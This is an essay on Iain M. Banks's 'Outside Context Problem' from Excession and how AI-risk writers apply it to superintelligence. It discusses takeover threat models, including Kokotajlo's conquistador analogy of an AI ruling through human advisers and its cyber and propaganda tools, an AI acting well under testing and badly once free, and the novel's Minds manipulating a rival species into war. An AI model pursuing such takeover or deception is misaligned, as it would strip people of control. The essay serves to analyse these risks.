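# The Outside Context Problem: Iain M. Banks's Idea from Excession and Its Use for Superintelligence

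## The passage in Excession and the novel around it

An Outside Context Problem is an event so far outside a society's experience that the society has no ready way to understand or respond to it, and it usually ends that society. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) introduced the term in his 1996 science fiction novel *Excession*, illustrating it with a steamship reaching an island whose people think themselves supreme. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 5* calls the phrase arguably his science fiction's most enduring contribution to the wider culture. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the term, and the image of conquest behind it, to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

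Banks published mainstream fiction as Iain Banks and added the "M." for science fiction at his publisher's request, as Norman recounts in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*. He published ten books about the Culture from 1987 to 2012, and *Excession* was the fifth. The Culture is a rich interstellar society of humanoids and machines that has done away with money, disease and involuntary death.

The Culture has no organised government. Power lies with the Minds, superintelligent AIs that run its ships and artificial habitats and choose to look after the people aboard. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) illustrates how far they surpass humans. A drone, one of the Culture's lesser machines, can check all its systems, scan its surroundings and hold an inward monologue in under two seconds. The Minds are far more capable than drones, and spend their leisure inventing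 universes with altered physical laws and living in them.

### The island and the ship

Banks begins by joking that most civilisations met an Outside Context Problem just once, in "the same way a sentence encountered a full stop". Eruditorum Press finds the line reminiscent of the comic novelist Douglas Adams and notes that the sentence itself ends with the words "full stop". A sentence has one full stop, at its end, so Banks is claiming both that a civilisation meets such a problem only once and that the meeting ends it. He qualifies these claims with "most civilisations" and "tended to".

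The passage then describes a tribe on an island. Its people have tamed the land and invented the wheel or writing. Their neighbours are "cooperative or enslaved", and they use their spare labour to raise temples to themselves. Then a "bristling lump of iron" appears in the bay, "sailless and trailing steam". Men come ashore with "long funny-looking sticks" and announce that they have discovered the islanders, who are now subjects of an Emperor. The Emperor likes "presents called tax", and his holy men want a word with the local priests.

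Banks describes the scene in the islanders' vocabulary. They have no word for a gun or a steam engine, so they see sticks and a lump of iron. They know about subjection, having enslaved some of their neighbours, but it has never occurred to them that somebody could cross the sea in such a ship and do the same to them. Nobody fires a shot, yet the islanders lose their independence, part of their wealth and probably their religion. Banks leaves open whether they also lose their lives. The steam, the guns and the missionaries suggest the nineteenth century more than the Spanish conquests that later writers on AI turned to.

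In the next sentence of the novel, which Goodreads' *Excession Quotes* prints with the rest of the passage, Banks writes that the same thing happened to whole planets when "somebody like the Affront chanced upon them first rather than, say, the Culture". The Affront are a fast-expanding species who practise systematic cruelty on their subject peoples. They are an Outside Context Problem for a planet without starships, but to the Culture they are "like an itch they couldn't scratch", an embarrassment to its conscience and no great danger. An Outside Context Problem is therefore always a problem for a particular society, and an event that destroys one may barely trouble another. Banks also plainly expects a planet to fare better if the Culture reaches it first, though the gap in power is at least as wide. The stronger party's intentions therefore matter even when the weaker one could do nothing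 to stop it.

Banks writes that the Culture has survived many minor Outside Context Problems, any of which could have destroyed it if handled badly. Its citizens' favourite candidates for the great one still to come are a swarm of machines that consumes the galaxy, an angry elder civilisation, and a sudden visit from Andromeda. Waiting for it is a recognised form of pessimism among people determined to find a threat even in utopia.

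These lines show that an Outside Context Problem can be imagined and need not be fatal. The Culture has a name for such problems, a stock illustration (Banks introduces the island as "the usual example") and a short list of likely candidates. It has also survived several of these problems.

### What the term requires

The island scene combines five features: the event has no precedent, the gap in power is enormous, the ship arrives suddenly, the encounter ends the society as it was, and it happens once. Banks also uses the term for cases that lack some of these features.

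Lack of precedent is the condition contained in the name itself, but it is narrower than it looks. The Culture has always had superiors. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a galaxy littered with the relics of elder cultures, into which the Culture emerged at a quiet moment "by a chance of timing". He later said in GamesRadar's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two* that there had always been hints of other sophisticated societies. SelfAwarePatterns (2026) notes in a review of the novel that inscrutable godlike beings had appeared in earlier books in the series. So the Minds know that greater powers exist, much as the islanders know about conquest. Both lack experience of the particular thing they face, and so have no tested way of dealing with it.

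The stronger opponent, by contrast, is a detail of the island example rather than a requirement of the concept. When SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks* (1997) asked him where humanity's next Outside Context Problem would come from, he first named a comet strike. A comet qualifies, though it is not an opponent, because people might be unable to stop it, just as the islanders are unable to stop the stronger power.

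It is less clear whether an Outside Context Problem has to be sudden. The steamship and the novel's alien object both appear suddenly, but the object then stays put long enough for fleets to converge on it and for the Minds to quarrel at length. Banks's idea seems to require only that the event come before the society has an answer to it. A gradual change could meet that condition if the society's understanding of it grew even more slowly.

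An Outside Context Problem threatens a society's survival, or at least its survival as an independent society, but does not always end it. The "minor" problems in the Culture's past counted because they *could* have been terminal. A society usually meets such a problem only once because the problem usually ends it, but a society that survives can meet another. The object in *Excession* had appeared thousands of years earlier and gone away without doing harm. The review at Dragonmount connects that earlier appearance with the conspiracy described below.

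The game that gave Banks part of the idea supports this looser reading. In *Civilization*, Sid Meier's 1991 strategy game, players start at the dawn of humanity and develop new technologies while building an empire. *Best 1996 Adventures (9)* (Glenn, 2020) traces the story to a 1996 interview with the magazine SFX, in which Banks described doing well "and then this great battleship comes steaming in" against a fleet of wooden sailing ships. Peter Tieryas discussed the game's influence on the novel in a 2015 article for Tor.com.

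The Daily Beast's *Nerdiness from Noah* (2013) quotes the remark at greater length. Explaining what a ship's Mind does for fun, Banks said that inventing a world with its own physics would be "the ultimate version of Civilisation". The game thus influenced both the Minds' favourite pastime and the Outside Context Problem that interrupts it. He added that he deleted the game from his hard drive when he started the book.

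A player caught like this knows exactly what a battleship is, because it is on the list of things to build later, but a rival has built one first. The islanders' predicament is worse because they have no such list. Banks said only that the game was "part of where the idea" came from, so the game cannot settle what he meant, but it suggests that he started from the experience of being hopelessly behind and added the incomprehension afterwards.

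### How the Minds respond

The Excession, which gives the novel its title, is a perfectly black sphere at the edge of Culture space that appears to be older than the universe. In Banks's invented physics, a layer of energy called the energy grid underlies ordinary space. The Excession interacts with this grid in ways the Culture had thought impossible, as Kirkus Reviews noted.

Ships that approach the Excession to examine it are pushed light years away, come under attack or disappear, according to SciFi Mind's *Excession by Iain M. Banks*. One of them, the *Fate Amenable To Change*, finds itself thirty light years from where it was less than a picosecond before, and cannot tell whether it moved or something moved it. In another passage, a ship realises that it is in an "Outside Context situation" and feels "as stupid and dumb-struck as any muddy savage confronted with explosives or electricity".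 The ship is one of the cleverest beings in the galaxy, yet it recognises that it is in the same position as the islanders.

The Minds know this and have an informal group, the Interesting Times Gang, whose job, according to Glenn, is to prepare for and confront Outside Context Problems. A society can evidently set up such a group even when it cannot specify the events it is preparing for. It is less clear whether the group does any good, because the Excession is a prize as well as a threat. According to Simon's Book Blog (2004), the Culture and its rivals think they might learn from it how to travel instantaneously and how to build weapons that can subvert the Minds themselves. Banks compared the behavior of some of his Minds to that of "barbarian kings presented with the promise of gold in the hills".

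Some members of the Gang have a different aim. They want to end the Affront's cruelty by any means, but the Culture cannot in conscience attack without a reason. They therefore manipulate the Affront into seizing a store of mothballed Culture warships and using them to claim the Excession, which gives the Culture grounds for war. Other Minds grow suspicious and try to expose the plot. The human characters hardly affect any of this. A *Strange Horizons* review of a later Culture novel identifies a small group of Minds as the characters who drive events in *Excession*, and finds that the book complicates the Culture's reputation for benevolence.

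The conspiracy takes up much of the response to the Excession, though it is easy to leave out when summarising the novel as a story of first contact. Several of the best minds available use the Excession, which they cannot understand, to settle a familiar quarrel. The war comes from them and the Affront, not from the Excession.

At the end of the novel, the *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship whose Mind had nominally left the Culture forty years before, heads for the Excession. It deploys 80,000 remote-controlled warships, far more force than anyone knew it had. The Excession responds with a wave of destructive energy that the ship cannot stop. As a last resort, the ship sends the Excession a full copy of its own mind. The wave halts, then the Excession vanishes and the brief war ends.

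The Excession speaks in the epilogue. It is a sentient being that serves as a bridge for travellers between universes and judges whether the civilisations it meets are fit to learn what lies beyond their own universe. It concludes that the Culture and its neighbours are not ready.

The Culture survives its Outside Context Problem without solving it. Its fleet achieves nothing against the object, and its scientists learn almost nothing from it. As far as the reader can tell, what helps is a disclosure by a ship that has run out of other ideas, and it works only because the object chooses to respond. The Culture avoids the full stop of the opening joke, but the stronger party controls the outcome throughout, as it did on the island.

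### The roles reversed

Critics noticed early that Banks had reversed the Culture's usual role. Simon's Book Blog reads the previous Culture novels partly as commentaries on colonial powers and the peoples they encountered, with the Culture as the more advanced side. In *Excession* the Culture is the less advanced side. SelfAwarePatterns calls this a role reversal of sorts, in which the Culture is still the most advanced of its group but the whole group is far inferior to whatever lies behind the sphere.

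Anyone who applies the term to AI reverses the roles a second time, making superintelligence the problem that humans face, whereas in the novel superintelligences face the problem themselves. This use is reasonable, since the island passage has nothing to do with machines and Banks offered it as a general illustration. But it leaves out the Culture, which is where Banks put his thoughts about living with superintelligence. The Culture's humans are as far below the Minds as the islanders are below the steamship's crew, yet the Minds are not an Outside Context Problem for them.

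Banks gave his reasons in a later novel, *Look to Windward* (2000), which Fetlińska discusses. People building an intelligence greater than their own would have no interest in making "a being which loathed you", and the Culture's machines kept something of the character of the species that made them. On this account, the Minds grew out of the society they now run rather than arriving from outside. In a 1996 interview, *Chris Mitchell meets the relentlessly imaginative Iain.M Banks*, Mitchell raised Banks's own suggestion that the Culture works only because its machines become intelligent enough to save people from themselves. As a novelist, Banks could take this as a premise without showing how anyone would bring it about. The later debate about AI took up the question of whether real superintelligence would arrive more like a Mind or more like the steamship.

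Banks did once suggest that a machine could be an Outside Context Problem. In the 1997 SFFWorld interview, his first candidate for humanity's next one was a comet, his second was that "the Internet becomes sentient or something", and his third was hostile aliens. He added that if such a problem did turn up, it would almost certainly be none of these and "a complete surprise".

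## Early uses for machine intelligence, 1993 to 2019

Banks mentioned the idea of a sentient Internet in 1997, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, had already written about it. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium three years before *Excession*, listed it as one of four ways in which an intelligence greater than ours might arise. The others were intelligent computers, people so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such an intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

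Vinge begins by comparing how fast animals and humans solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because a species has to try out changes in the world. Humans can try out changes in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A better mind would be faster still, and could also speed up the design of even better minds. Vinge credited this last idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design their own successors. Vinge called the result the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

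Vinge based his evidence that prediction would fail on his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will make possible, had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner. Novelists' difficulties are weak evidence about the future itself, but his argument about the speed of progress helps explain them. Forecasts of technology usually assume that people of roughly our abilities will do the inventing, and that assumption would fail if machines smarter than us did it faster.

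Despite the wall, Vinge predicted that competition would make the Singularity impossible to prevent, that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail, and that humanity might die out. These predictions are consistent with the wall if it hides the details of the future but not the broad relations between humans and machines. He was sure, for example, that such a machine would not be our tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He inferred this from a single past case, the rise of humans above other animals, but those animals did not build humans. Vinge recognized this difference, writing that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, which Banks's islanders never had.

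He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. At a million times human speed, the figure Vinge used, it would have nearly two years to think for every minute that passed for its keepers. A strongly superhuman mind is more than a fast human one, though Vinge found it hard to be precise about what it would be like. To show that speed is not enough, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The crew of Banks's steamship are superhuman in neither sense. They are people with better machines, which the islanders could eventually learn to operate.

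Vinge expected people to talk about the Singularity routinely as it approached. "Yet when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise", he wrote, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The citizens of the Culture are in a similar position, because they already have favourite candidates for the great Outside Context Problem they have yet to meet.

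### Banks's term and the alien message

The clearest use of "Outside Context Problem" to describe machine intelligence before 2020 is Banks's own passing remark in 1997. He gave no argument for it. Examples from other writers are hard to find, even though Eruditorum Press considers the island passage very possibly the most-quoted paragraph of Banks's career. Two writers who did bring Banks into discussions of AI were interested in the Minds instead.

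Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of superintelligence, discussed the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* in 2008. He described the Minds as "artificial superintelligences decillions of bits big" that hold the society together. He also noted that the first Culture novel introduces the Culture through an enemy agent who is convinced that it will end life's meaning. In *When the Machine Started*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2011) joined a debate about what people will do when the machines take over. He joked that Banks's novels were "repeated modeling exercises with slight parameter variations", which showed that true AI would free people for parties, complicated games and a great deal of sex. Both writers drew on Banks for a picture of life alongside superintelligence rather than for the shock of its arrival.

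In 2014 an article in The Independent used an image closer to the steamship, without mentioning Banks. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation: "We'll arrive in a few decades." Nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here" and promise to leave the lights on, they wrote, yet this was "more or less what is happening with AI". In an earlier version, which appears in *We should take Skynet seriously*, the aliens send "a text message".

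The four scientists thought AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but found little serious research on the question outside a few non-profit institutes. They touched on incomprehension when they imagined AI "developing weapons we cannot even understand", but their main point was that people had a warning and were ignoring it.

With such a message, the islanders would have known that stronger visitors were coming and roughly when to expect them. They could have posted lookouts, questioned travellers from other islands and argued about whether to fight or bargain. A chief who did nothing for thirty years would deserve blame, unlike the islanders in Banks's scene, who had no warning.

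They would not have learned from the message what a gun is, however. They would probably have prepared for a very large fleet of war canoes, the strongest enemy they could picture. A warning prevents surprise at the arrival itself, but it may leave most of the surprise at what arrives. The comparison with aliens also understates people's influence, because people decide whether and how to build AI, whereas aliens would set out on their own.

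### Strategies we could not foresee

Yudkowsky's concept of cognitive uncontainability is the closest technical counterpart to Banks's idea. He described it on Arbital, an online reference work that covered AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One agent is cognitively uncontainable for another if the second cannot foresee all the strategies available to the first.

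Whether this holds depends on the setting as well as on the two minds. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a patient person can work through all of them, and even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player. The real world is far more complicated. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* links richer settings with greater uncontainability, but it also cautions that every game and every computer is part of the real world. For example, a machine that cannot win on the board might still persuade its opponent to resign.

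In the strong form, the smarter agent knows facts that we lack and can use them to devise strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person might not think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would understand the idea once somebody suggested it. They would not see why an air conditioner would work, even if they had the complete design. It relies on a fluid that takes up heat as it evaporates and releases it as it condenses under pressure, and nobody in the eleventh century knew enough physics to see how that could cool a room.

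This difficulty affects any attempt to keep a superintelligence safe by reading its plans before it acts, but it is more serious in some cases than in others. People can often check a mathematical proof that they could never have found, because the proof contains everything they need to judge it. They could also test the air conditioner by running it, and little harm would result if it failed. Checking and testing are of little help when a plan depends on unknown facts and has effects that nobody can reverse.

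The islanders face the strong form of cognitive uncontainability when they look at the guns and see funny-looking sticks. But not every Outside Context Problem involves cognitive uncontainability, since Banks's comet has no strategies. The Minds are also cognitively uncontainable for the Culture's humans without being an Outside Context Problem for them.

Even if we cannot foresee a superintelligence's strategies, we may be able to forecast the outcome of a conflict with it. In chess, a weaker player cannot predict every move of a much better player, because anyone who could would be able to play just as well. The weaker player can still expect to lose. Chess federations forecast results with the Elo rating system, which uses past results and ignores the moves. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts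 as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many people who expect superintelligence to end in disaster think it is impossible to predict precisely what would happen after one escaped, yet they tend to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life. They also think the loss of control would be permanent, like the full stop in Banks's joke.

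The chess comparison supports only part of this forecast. Chess ratings are calculated from earlier games, and there is no such record for humanity against a superintelligence. Chess players also want opposite results, but we would need a separate argument about a superintelligence's goals to conclude that it would oppose us. One such argument is that a machine in need of more computing power might cover the Earth with data centres and level cities to make room for them.

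Arbital's *Context disaster* uses a similar-sounding term for a different problem, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak or being tested and then badly once it is smarter or free to act.

### Unawareness and black swans

Cognitive uncontainability concerns an opponent's strategies. Decision theorists study a more general condition called unawareness, in which a person has not thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it improbable.

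Suppose an islander estimates what will cause the next disaster. He gives a storm 60 percent, a drought 30 percent and a raid by the neighbours 10 percent. These add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for the steamship. He left it out because he has never thought of it, not because he judged it impossible or unlikely.

This affects how he learns. Somebody who gave the ship one chance in a thousand would raise that figure on seeing smoke far out at sea. Under the standard rule for revising probabilities, an explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence, so an explanation that starts at zero stays at zero. The islander has to explain the smoke with the ideas he already has, and may conclude that lightning has set fire to a canoe.

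He could reserve 5 percent for "something else", which would shrink the other figures to 57, 28.5 and 9.5 percent. This is an improvement, since he now admits that his list may be incomplete, but he still doesn't know what to prepare. Suppose he is considering war canoes, which would prevent 40 units of damage in a raid and make no difference in a storm or a drought. Counting only the dangers he knows, the canoes would prevent an average of 9.5 percent of 40, or 3.8 units.

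To finish the sum, he needs to know what the canoes are worth against "something else". His decision depends on that figure, and he has no basis for estimating it. The canoes might prevent 100 units of damage, or they might provoke a stronger visitor and cause 100 more. Five percent of 100 is 5, so their overall value could be anything from −1.2 to 8.8 units.

He might look at how often something unforeseen has struck the island in the past, and how much harm it did. That is a sensible way to plan for surprises of a familiar size, but his people have no experience of anything like the ship. Precautions such as stored food, a lookout and a refuge inland would help against many different troubles. The 5 percent is a reason to take them, though none would stop the men with the guns.

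The example also helps to distinguish Banks's idea from the black swan, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb made famous in his 2007 book of that name. Taleb's black swan is an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme effect, and that people explain afterwards as if they could have predicted it. For the islander, a storm ten times worse than any in memory would qualify. He knows that storms happen but underestimates how bad they can get, and afterwards he understands what happened. The ship's arrival is a kind of event he had never considered, and he still cannot explain the ship when it is anchored in front of him.

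Taleb's black swan overlaps with the outside context problem. His definition is broad enough to include events that nobody had imagined, and he stresses that what surprises one party may not surprise another. His example is a turkey that doesn't know the butcher plans to kill it. But a black swan can be good luck, and a society can live through many of them.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularised the phrase "unknown unknowns" in 2002 for things we do not know that we do not know. They can be of any scale, so an unsuspected crack in a canoe counts as one. An unknown unknown stops being one as soon as somebody notices it, but the islanders' Outside Context Problem is only beginning when they see the steamship drop anchor.

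Superintelligence had stopped being an unknown unknown long before 2020. Vinge had predicted when it would arrive, and Hawking and his co-authors had compared it to a visit announced in advance. But people could still be unaware of things such a machine might do. Somebody who accepts Yudkowsky's argument is like the islander with his 5 percent, and can say that there are probably strategies nobody has thought of, but not what they are.

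## The Spanish conquests as a precedent for AI takeover, 2020 to 2026

Banks took his steamship from the history of colonial conquest, and writers on AI risk have since used the same history as evidence on whether a small group of outsiders can seize a much larger society. The question matters to them because an AI that tried to take control of the world would also start out small. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such a group can succeed in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written while he was at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.

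Kokotajlo was answering the argument that an AI would need "god-like" intelligence or technology to take over the world. According to this argument, a new AI would begin in a laboratory with little money and no army, and to take over it would need more power than the rest of the world combined. In one version, the example was China, which is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world. He offered three conquerors of the early sixteenth century as counterexamples.

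### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. In Kokotajlo's telling, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, then marched to the coast and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. An uprising drove the Spaniards out of the capital in mid-1520, and they regrouped in the nearby state of Tlaxcala.

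According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault in May 1521. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. On these figures, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of Cortés's army, and the two armies may have been about the same size.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at their meeting and took him prisoner. The Spaniards governed through Atahualpa and later through puppet rulers, but did not secure the whole region until 1572.

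Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped draw up a plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He had carried it out by 1513, seven years later, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war. But he wanted much less than Cortés and Pizarro did, since he meant to hold ports rather than rule empires.

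Kokotajlo attributed these victories partly to technology, but he did not think technology alone was enough. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guessed that the conquistadors also had more strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had gained through practice. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

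Better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and propaganda might therefore be enough for an AI to take over, without swarms of self-replicating nanobots or the power to persuade anyone of anything. The AI would not have to fight humanity as a whole either. Kokotajlo imagined a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

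Kokotajlo expected the complaint that he had chosen only successful conquerors. He answered that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within thirty years could hardly be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case before he went looking and found Afonso. After his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* in June 2020, somebody asked about failed expeditions. He guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Other conquests were slower. The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent city fell only in 1697.

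### How much disease explains

Several readers, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed people in the Americas, who had no immunity, while earlier exposure protected most Europeans. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases and where Europeans conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century. If disease was the main cause, he argued, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pandemics and has little to do with small advantages in weapons or cunning.

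Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that in Mexico it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He also argued that if a small force beats a society 10,000 times its size after an epidemic has removed 90 percent of that society's strength, it has still beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this underestimated the effect of an epidemic, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and stop functioning, which would reduce its strength by much more than 90 percent.

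So the disagreement is about how well the two empires still worked when the Spaniards attacked. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, yet the city installed another ruler and withstood a siege of more than two months the following summer. The Aztec state seems to have been weakened but not to have collapsed. Barnett's objection is stronger for the Incas, because they had been fighting each other when Pizarro arrived.

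Historians also differ on how much disease mattered. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend accepts that disease may not have decided the war in Mexico, because it weakened both the Aztecs and the Spaniards' allies. Matthew Restall lists epidemic disease first among five causes of the Spanish victories, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

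Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew this caveat after reading "three giant history books" and declared that his original claims were correct. He may have been wrong to drop it, because both empires were divided, regardless of the effect of disease, and the Spaniards needed those divisions to find allies. Keeping the caveat would have weakened his argument only slightly, since he had already pointed out that civil wars and rebellions are common.

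### What Kokotajlo changed

Kokotajlo had written the essay from Wikipedia articles. Before reading further, he published predictions with probabilities, then scored them against William H. Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests. He had been 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease, and he did. He moved horses above steel armour in his ranking of Spanish technologies. He also added the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan, which he had overlooked and now thought might have been necessary.

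The evidence that the Spanish had an advantage in cunning was weaker. Before reading Prescott, Kokotajlo had put a 65 percent probability on finding that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but afterward he judged it "unclear". Aztec intelligence-gathering was also better than he had expected. The evidence from Peru fitted his expectations better. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico and walked unarmed into Pizarro's ambush. But that is a difference in information rather than cunning, and the Incas might have been as wary as anyone if they had heard the news.

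In his June talk, Kokotajlo said that his overall opinion had not changed, but he offered a clearer model of conquest. He now called a military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins a small battle, gains allies from it and uses them in the next one. Some rivals join without a fight because they expect others to join. This answers the original argument better than the appeal to cunning did, because such a conqueror only has to be stronger than the next opponent rather than everybody else at once.

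Prescott was a doubtful authority, however. Historians are still trying to escape his influence, judging by the title of Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024). Kokotajlo's estimate of Cortés's chances without disease relied on the belief that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but Townsend thinks he had not.

### What the Mexica understood

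Townsend dates Moctezuma's arrest to April 1520, when the rival Spanish force had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. She doubts an earlier date because about 500 Spaniards with a single translator depended on a city of a quarter of a million for their daily food. Cortés had men who could build ships, yet he sent nobody word of his triumph for months, and his own account alternates between describing Moctezuma as a prisoner and as in control. He also had a legal motive for claiming an early surrender, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that fell in a just war. If Townsend is right, the emperor's seizure, one of the best examples of cunning in Kokotajlo's essay, was a desperate gamble.

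She also rejects the story that the Mexica, the people who ruled the Aztec empire, took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that they did. His former chaplain, who had not been to Mexico, published the claim in 1552, and the full legend of Cortés as the returning god Quetzalcoatl appeared in the 1560s. Some of its authors descended from Mexica nobles and needed to explain why their families had failed to foresee the invasion.

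Moctezuma seems to have acted as an experienced ruler would. He had the coast watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and relays of messengers then reported on the march inland. He asked priests and sages across the empire to search their libraries for an account of these strangers, and they found none. This put him in the position of the islanders in Banks's passage, but not for long. Townsend argues that he let the Spaniards into the capital because he already understood that he could not beat them quickly in open country. A battle with heavy losses outside his own city would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

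His warriors learned too. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They captured crossbowmen and apparently tried to make them shoot at their countrymen or teach the Mexica to shoot. When they captured a cannon, they saw that they lacked the powder and skill to fire it, so they sank it in the lake. Unlike Banks's islanders, they came to know what a gun does. Mexica accounts written down a generation later describe how soldiers aimed their guns and which wounds killed.

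They lacked ships and the means to make such weapons. Seven ships with men and supplies reached the Spaniards in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, and Townsend finds that nearby towns tended to change sides when help arrived. The 500 local warriors in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would have had no such ships to supply them, which is reason enough to expect them to fail, however cunning they were. Ships also carried information across the ocean. The artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in Brussels in 1520, about a year before Tenochtitlan fell, when the Mexica were still unsure what to call the people who had taken the treasures.

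Townsend concludes that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win. Restall counts Spanish superiority among his seven myths. He accepts that steel swords gave the Spanish a real advantage but thinks guns mattered little, because cannons were hard to move and damp air spoiled the powder. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, found him on "less solid ground" here. The final campaign suggests the review was right, since Cortés had been fighting for several weeks before he recorded the first death among his own men. Neither historian, though, thinks the Mexica lost because they were too bewildered to respond.

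### The allies' mistake

Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes how this worked in Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire, although Kokotajlo calls it a city that was thinking about rebelling. It fought the Spaniards before joining them, and then supplied food, a refuge, knowledge of how the Aztecs fought, and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

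The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone, but the Spaniards used force to win their support. Cortés reported burning more than ten of their villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses. Townsend thinks these attacks persuaded the Tlaxcalans to become allies, since they already had one powerful enemy and could not risk another. The diplomacy that Kokotajlo admired depended on horsemen who could reach undefended villages faster than anyone could protect them.

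The allies misjudged what would follow. In central Mexico a victorious city usually took tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. According to Carballo, the allies expected a similar arrangement, but Spain was building an empire that it meant to control directly. The Tlaxcalans spent the rest of the century bargaining for some self-government. They had understood the guns and horses well enough to want them on their side, but they had no experience of the kind of rule the Spanish would impose.

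Kokotajlo's scenario of people with AI advisers allows for the same mistake. A government or company that uses a powerful AI against its rivals might be right that the AI will help it win, but wrong about who will be in charge afterwards. People today do have an advantage over the peoples of Mexico, who had no word for "Indian" and so no obvious common cause against the newcomers. The word "human" already names what people share, though they might not act on it when they saw a chance to defeat an old enemy.

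### Japan and the steamships

Japan's experience was closer to Banks's scene than Mexico's was. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy anchored near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open relations with the United States. The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, had kept out almost all Westerners for two centuries and had no ship that could fight his. It signed a treaty the following year. By the end of 1858 it had given up control of Japan's tariffs and the right to try many foreigners in Japanese courts.

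No foreign power conquered Japan, however. Opponents of the shogunate overthrew it in 1868, and the new Meiji government built a conscript army, a steam navy and modern industry. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia. Japan did not escape unharmed, since its old political order fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival, but it remained independent and became a great power within two generations.

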